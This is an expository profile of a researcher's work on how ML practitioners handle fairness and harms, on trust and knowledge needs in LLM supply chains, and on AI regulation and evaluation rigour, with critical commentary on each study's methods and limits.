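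All 30 participants received data from a hypothetical hospital that wanted to cut costs, and had to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a similar task, predicting how much people would use medical services. The researchers compared the newcomers' work before and after the tutorial, and compared participants with different backgrounds.

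On the first task, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness metrics. After the tutorial, they began to discuss whether the model's outputs were unfair, how to correct them and how much that would reduce accuracy. Experienced users said that toolkits saved them time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who could not code.

But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every available metric without considering what it meant, or approved a model once a few arbitrarily chosen metrics reached a certain value. The 12 included six of the ten participants new to fairness, four of the nine with some experience of it, and two of the eleven with the most. One participant complained that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

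Balayn and colleagues found that toolkits did not draw participants' attention to harms beyond unfair outputs, such as environmental damage or poor working conditions for crowd workers, but they found no evidence that toolkits distracted from these harms either. This finding is weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

The before-and-after comparison also had no control group, because every newcomer who did the second task had taken the tutorial. The interviewers had meanwhile asked about harms that participants had missed, and one newcomer said the conversation had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from being questioned for an hour.

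That possibility fits another finding, that how people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. Seven participants had learned about it through contact with researchers and three through interdisciplinary teams, and all ten chose metrics to suit the case. Four others mentioned ethics courses that had introduced toolkits, but did not reflect on any harms during the interview. A fifth, whose course had used practical cases, identified several harms.

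Training could also mislead. Three participants who had read *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, concluded that energy consumption was a concern only for such models. Some newcomers understood "bias" only as a statistical skew, such as noise from one blood pressure monitor, and did not connect it to discrimination.

Employers limited what participants could do. Many said their organisations set no requirements about harms and left it unclear who was responsible for them. Several worked on harms as volunteers. Developers could report a problem, but whoever had requested the model usually decided whether to deploy it. One participant had suggested in a job interview that a music service should recommend music worth listening to, and the manager replied that the company was all about revenue.

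Balayn and colleagues recommended teaching with realistic cases, warnings in toolkits, and regulation that makes organisations give some employees the time and training to investigate harms. They were cautious about the warnings, since Fairlearn already had some and users did not always heed them. They acknowledged that 30 interviews cannot establish which factors cause better practice. People who care about discrimination may both seek out researchers and choose metrics more carefully, in which case contact with researchers might make little difference. The paper won the best student paper award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

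Balayn and Gadiraju returned to the subject in *Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025), after Balayn had moved to Microsoft Research. They compared developers' concerns and practices with earlier findings on algorithmic fairness, and also examined badly defined tasks, inappropriate datasets and energy-intensive infrastructure. From 30 interviews, they concluded that developers shared no standard for which harms to worry about or how to respond. The agreement with the toolkit study is some evidence for this conclusion, but both studies used 30 practitioners with varying experience of ML and fairness. If these were the same people, the later paper analyses their answers further but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

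Balayn co-authored a related study of how people judge the fairness of automated decisions, led by Mireia Yurrita, also at TU Delft. It won a best paper award in 2023 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. Another paper Balayn co-authored, led by Gaole He, won the best paper award at HCOMP in 2022.

### The thesis and its limits

Balayn defended the thesis on 4 October 2023. It describes a gap between research and practice that is partly technical, because many published methods require access to data or model parameters that developers do not have. The gap is also social, because developers differ in what they know and what they consider harmful, and organisational, because of obstacles such as business pressure and unclear responsibility.

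The tools in the thesis address only technical problems, and only by diagnosing model failures. Balayn left methods for repairing models to future work and did not examine solutions to organisational problems in depth. This was a reasonable limit for one doctorate, but the toolkit interviews suggest that it excludes much of what prevents developers from acting. For example, a developer might use the interface to show that a model relies on the wrong features, but the client could still deploy it.

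The evidence also comes from small groups of volunteers, whom the researchers found largely through their own networks, social media and recommendations from other participants. Balayn noted that studies of developers who work on a given type of model may find too few willing participants for statistical tests. Hypothetical scenarios made the answers comparable but removed the deadlines, colleagues and clients that shape real projects.

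The thesis mainly concerns developers who train their own models to classify images or rows of data. Balayn listed newer models such as ChatGPT as a subject for later research. A developer who builds a product on such a model usually cannot inspect its training data or correct the choices made by the company that trained it. Balayn later studied these relations between organisations in interviews on AI supply chains.

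## From developers to AI supply chains, 2023 to 2026

Balayn's posts from 2023 onwards, as listed in the *Curriculum Vitae*, overlapped, and the first two began before the thesis defence. From April to August 2023, Balayn was a postdoctoral researcher at TU Delft, spending 40% of the time in the computer science faculty and 60% in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. Balayn was then a visiting researcher in the machine learning trust and governance team at ServiceNow, a business software company, from August 2023 to May 2024. From September 2023 to October 2024, Balayn was also a guest researcher at the University of Trento in Italy and at TU Delft. A second Delft post, with Gürses, ran from March to October 2024. Balayn then joined Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability (FATE) in New York, before moving to RC Trust in September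 2026.

Most of the work from these years concerns AI supply chains, meaning the organisations, people, data, models and computing services that together produce an AI system. In *Misguided*, Balayn and Gürses (2024) gave the example of a postal service that adopts a chatbot for customer questions. It might buy the chatbot from Salesforce, which adapts OpenAI's large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI may train the model on Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud and pay crowd workers to label data. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about a missing parcel, any of these companies may have caused the error, and the postal service may not be able to tell which.

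Researchers disagree on where an AI supply chain begins and ends. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2026), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, found the term ambiguous and proposed a definition that runs from infrastructure to electronic waste. Balayn's interviews on LLMs cover a shorter part of the chain, mostly between the companies that build LLM services and those that buy them.

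### Who trusts whom

At ServiceNow, Balayn interviewed 71 practitioners from 12 private organisations about how companies produce and use LLM services. They included engineers, lawyers, product managers and designers, as well as people who used the services at work. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which received an honourable mention at CHI, analyses what they said about trust. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and an hour and were semi-structured, with prepared topics and room for follow-up questions. Balayn asked about daily work and relations with other organisations, and generally waited for participants to bring up trust themselves.

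Earlier studies had mostly examined whether users trust an AI system. Balayn and colleagues took a broader definition from organisational psychology, in which people trust someone or something when they expect a good result despite uncertainty and the risk of harm. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the other party is. People judge trustworthiness by the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence towards them.

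Decisions about trust began long before anyone used a service. At one provider, an engineer had to convince a product manager and then an AI governance board of a system's quality before the company could release it. Two-thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust of LLM services, for instance because of errors or privacy risks. Providers also had to trust their customers. One employee said customers tried early versions without anyone checking that every tester knew the limits, because there was no time to explain them.

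Many participants judged a system by the company behind it. A product manager at a customer organisation said that, after a long relationship and joint work sessions, the organisation saw the provider as an authority and trusted its systems without much checking. The manager had begun to doubt this approach: "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify' situation." Another customer's engineer would not have felt comfortable adopting the provider's LLMs without years of good experience with its other software, though such experience does not guarantee that the LLMs are reliable.

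Missing knowledge made such mistakes more likely. The chains involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, too many for anyone to check them all. In the paper's supplement, Balayn and colleagues cited research showing that fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further for a particular task, can weaken the model's safety. Yet some participants thought that a fine-tuned model was trustworthy as long as the original was. Some managers and customers did not know that providers kept updating the systems, so they never reconsidered their first judgement. A product manager at a provider said that people assumed a problem was someone else's "down the line", so no one ever dealt with it.

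Distrust could also be mistaken. An AI governance officer at a provider described a customer that distrusted a service because the customer did not understand that a filter could stop the model's bad outputs. This example is weaker evidence than the product manager's because it comes from the seller. Filters miss some bad outputs, and the customer may have had good reasons for its doubts.

Unequal power meant that some people relied on a company or system they did not trust. Thirteen employees of providers distrusted their employer because of a lack of ethics in its LLM services, but stayed to keep their jobs. The governance officer wanted the company to do more than the law required, but said releasing products quickly was a matter of survival. Two participants thought the need to win customers' trust could lead companies to present misleading evidence. Participants did not talk about power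 directly, so this part of the analysis depends more on the researchers' interpretation.

Balayn and colleagues suggested that customers should know their direct suppliers well and place "blind" but calibrated trust in companies further up the chain. The postal service would examine Salesforce and rely on Salesforce's judgement of OpenAI. This works only if every company checks the next one, but interviewees described companies that assume someone else will. Two of their other proposals would help more. Independent auditors could examine companies and the evidence they advertise, and the provider could be responsible for testing and correcting the service after launch.

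### What practitioners need to know

*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reported early results on what information the 71 practitioners wanted. It gave the number of organisations as 10, not 12. The most common topics were the decisions behind an LLM's design (discussed by 53%) and the reasons for its outputs (47%). Only 22% mentioned the model's limits, and 2% mentioned fairness metrics. These percentages probably describe only some of the participants, since no whole number of people out of 71 rounds to 2%.

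Several practitioners whose organisations deployed AI systems admitted that they did not know what harms these could cause, and so did not know what to ask. One participant believed that making a system transparent necessarily makes its outputs fair. Others knew what information they needed but could not get it. For example, a team that tested LLMs for social biases could not access information about who the customers and users were. Participants never mentioned many of the items that earlier researchers had considered important. Balayn and colleagues concluded that lawmakers cannot decide what companies must disclose just by asking practitioners what they want.

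Balayn had also co-written *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), which reviewed policies and standards on explainable AI in the EU, the US and the UK and compared them with research on explanations. It made recommendations on the definition, feasibility and usability of explanations, and on who should be accountable for providing them. Balayn and Gürses had left explainability out of their EDRi report, but this review covered how rules on explanations could work if governments adopt them.

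*Centering Knowledge Along the Responsible LLM Supply Chain*, a 2026 paper for CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, draws on 71 interviews to classify the knowledge that practitioners need by how abstract it is, its theme and its nature. The classification is partly meant to separate AI literacy, transparency and explainability, which participants often confused. In the postal example, a manager might need AI literacy to know that LLMs in general can invent answers, transparency to know which model Salesforce used, and an explanation to know why the chatbot told one customer that a parcel was lost. A rule that requires only "transparency" could leave the manager without the literacy or the explanation.

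### Research from inside a company

Of the study's 71 participants, 48 worked for its two LLM providers, including 34 at one provider. Three of the trust paper's five authors, Balayn, Fanny Rancourt and Fabio Casati, were affiliated with ServiceNow. The researchers recruited through their professional network, and some already knew participants who worked at the same company or a related one. They disclosed this and said they had assured participants that the interviews would not affect the organisations involved.

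This access let Balayn interview many people in one company, compare their accounts and learn, for example, that user-experience researchers and engineers disagreed about how urgent safety features were. Thirteen employees said they distrusted their employer, which suggests that participants could speak fairly freely. Still, someone willing to criticise an employer in general may not want to describe a particular failure to a researcher with ties to the company.

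The interviews cannot show how common these problems are in the industry. The sample included no public institutions and no developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt. Much of the evidence about customers' misunderstandings came from providers' staff. Balayn and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in the sample and called for research on how well the factors they found predict misplaced trust.

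### Regulating how companies produce software

In *Misguided*, published in Internet Policy Review on 30 September 2024, Balayn and Gürses used the supply chain view to argue that regulators should focus on the environments in which companies produce digital services instead of on AI, the latest product of those environments. In *Beyond Debiasing*, they had already called for audits along the supply chain.

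Their argument starts with a change in the software industry that predates chatbots. A postal service once had to commission its software or hire engineers to build it, which was slow and often failed. Since the 2000s, companies have increasingly rented out software as an online service, assembled it from other companies' services and updated it continuously. A provider can now watch how thousands of customers use its product and change it for all of them at once. The postal service may not know where a change came from, and may not be powerful enough to refuse it. When asked, Balayn and Gürses said that "not a lot" of this was specific to AI.

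Balayn and Gürses accepted that AI models cause some harms of their own, such as biased or invented answers and leaks of private data. But they argued that this way of producing software makes such harms harder to fix. If Salesforce corrects the chatbot so that it serves all groups of customers equally well, the correction may stop working when OpenAI updates the underlying model. Large companies that control much of the chain can coordinate repairs more easily, so Balayn and Gürses feared that demands for trustworthy AI could make these companies even more powerful.

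The AI Act instead bases its strictest duties mostly on what an organisation uses a system for, such as deciding who gets a loan. A good argument for this approach is that a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the bank rents its model from a cloud company or builds it in-house. Rules about software production would not specify which errors the bank should avoid. Rules based on use are also less likely to become outdated than Balayn and Gürses suggested, because banks will still score credit when the technology changes. Their criticism applies better to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late in response to the newest systems.

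Balayn and Gürses also overstated their case when they wrote that these production environments had so far eluded regulation. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch. Balayn and Gürses did call it promising that the AI Act divides responsibilities among the companies in a chain, though they doubted that it dealt adequately with constant updates or the concentration of computing power. They proposed no specific rules. Their argument is a good reason to add rules about updates and dependence on suppliers, but a weaker one for paying less attention to how organisations use AI.

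### Cameras in the pig barn

Rules that target high-risk uses are most likely to miss harms in places that seem harmless. *Regulations for Pigs Biting AI infrastructures!?* (Balayn and Gürses, 2025) presented preliminary results from interviews about AI services in farms, factories and offices. It focused on pig farms, where providers, typically start-ups, use cameras and computer vision to weigh pigs remotely or detect disease early.

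To use the cameras, farmers had to run cables between the pens, bring in an internet connection and protect a server room from the dust. Pigs bit the cables. To make predictions more reliable, providers tried standard cameras, different lighting and limits on the animals' movement. Large industrial farms, whose barns are already standardised, can make such changes more easily than small ones.

Farmers also took on the work of checking the system's predictions and reporting mistakes. Some farm workers and zoologists helped providers label videos of pigs or choose what to predict. Balayn and Gürses worried that farmers would gradually lose skills they had learned by working closely with the animals, while the provider gained that knowledge. Because the provider also maintained the cameras, a farmer could not easily switch to another company. If the provider went bankrupt or changed its priorities,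 the farm might have to change its operations.

The software had more trouble detecting darker pigs than lighter ones. A provider could try to fix this by collecting more pictures of dark pigs, much as a company might debias a face-recognition system, but it has little reason to pay for them if few customers keep dark breeds. Balayn and Gürses feared that farmers would instead switch to breeds the software detects well, further reducing biodiversity.

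Policymakers could address some of these harms one at a time, for example by making sure that farmers are paid for labelling videos. Balayn and Gürses argued that farmers would still depend on the provider, and asked whether companies could sell such systems as finished products instead of services. A farmer who owned the software could keep using it if the provider closed, but would still need someone to repair the cameras.

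The study is more convincing on how the services work now than on their long-term effects. Balayn and Gürses did not report how many people they interviewed, and they presented the loss of skills and breeds as risks rather than measured changes. Researchers could test the prediction about breeds by comparing farms before and after they install the cameras.

### Evaluation and rigour at Microsoft Research

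At Microsoft Research, Balayn worked under Hanna Wallach on how practitioners evaluate LLM systems and on the gap between AI policies and practice. A related paper, *Position* (2025), treats the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those in the social sciences. Before building a test, evaluators should define a broad idea explicitly and list its observable signs, a step the paper calls systematization. The muddled terms in the hostile-language research that Balayn surveyed in 2021 show why this step is needed.

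*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric for judging such definitions. The rubric covers points such as how the people involved might misunderstand a definition and what concerns it might raise for disadvantaged groups. An explicit definition of toxicity would let people who disagree with it see what they are disagreeing with, though it would not settle whose opinion is right.

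*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), with Balayn as third of ten authors, argued that AI researchers usually understand rigour as the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods, often with large datasets and many comparisons. A study can meet this standard, they argued, and still be worthless. Their example was software that claims to infer criminality from faces, which Balayn and Gürses had also dismissed as pseudoscience.

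They proposed six kinds of rigour. The table applies each to a hypothetical test of a toxicity filter.

| Kind of rigour | What it concerns | Question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Background knowledge and assumptions | Is there good reason to think a model can recognise toxicity without context? |
| Normative | Norms and values that shape the work | Should the filter follow the majority's opinion? |
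| Conceptual | The meaning of the main concepts | What counts as "toxic"? |
| Methodological | The choice and use of methods | Do the test sentences resemble what users will write? |
| Reporting | The presentation of findings | Did the researchers publish results for different groups of readers, or only an average? |
| Interpretative | The conclusions | Does success on Wikipedia comments justify claims about other websites? |

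Olteanu and colleagues drew these ideas from research on responsible AI, which studies the technology's effects on people and society, but argued that they apply to all AI research. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides rigour more simply, into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds, and describes the earlier six-part scheme as oriented toward responsible AI practices. Normative rigour is probably the most disputable of the six. Researchers can state their values openly but may never agree on whether those values are appropriate, and a harmful project could be carried out with great care. Olteanu and colleagues offered the scheme as a basis for discussion rather than as strict criteria, so it is more useful for finding gaps in a study than for deciding whether to publish it.

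### From supply chains to standards

Balayn continued the supply chain research while at Microsoft. *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?* (Cha, Widder and colleagues, 2026) proposed a meetup at CHI 2026 for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), with Balayn and Jat Singh among the five organisers. The organisers argued that the field should look beyond what happens between a user and a screen. For example, a farmer's experience of an AI system also depends on the subscription contract and on who repairs the cameras. They also suggested studying AI sovereignty, the attempt by countries and others to control the AI they depend on, by asking who wants this control and over which parts of the chain.

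Balayn's trust study cited a 2023 paper on accountability in algorithmic supply chains that Singh co-wrote. Balayn joined Singh's group a few months after the meetup and, according to Wilking, is beginning to study how AI standards are made, particularly how the people who write them understand and govern supply chains. The subject is timely because most of the European standards for the AI Act are still unfinished.

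The ServiceNow interviews showed that people in the same supply chain expected different things of an LLM and of each other, a problem that standards could address. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024), a workshop paper, had suggested that companies agree on common expectations and use them to judge whether a system is trustworthy. A standard might specify whether OpenAI, Salesforce or the postal service must retest the postal chatbot after each model update.
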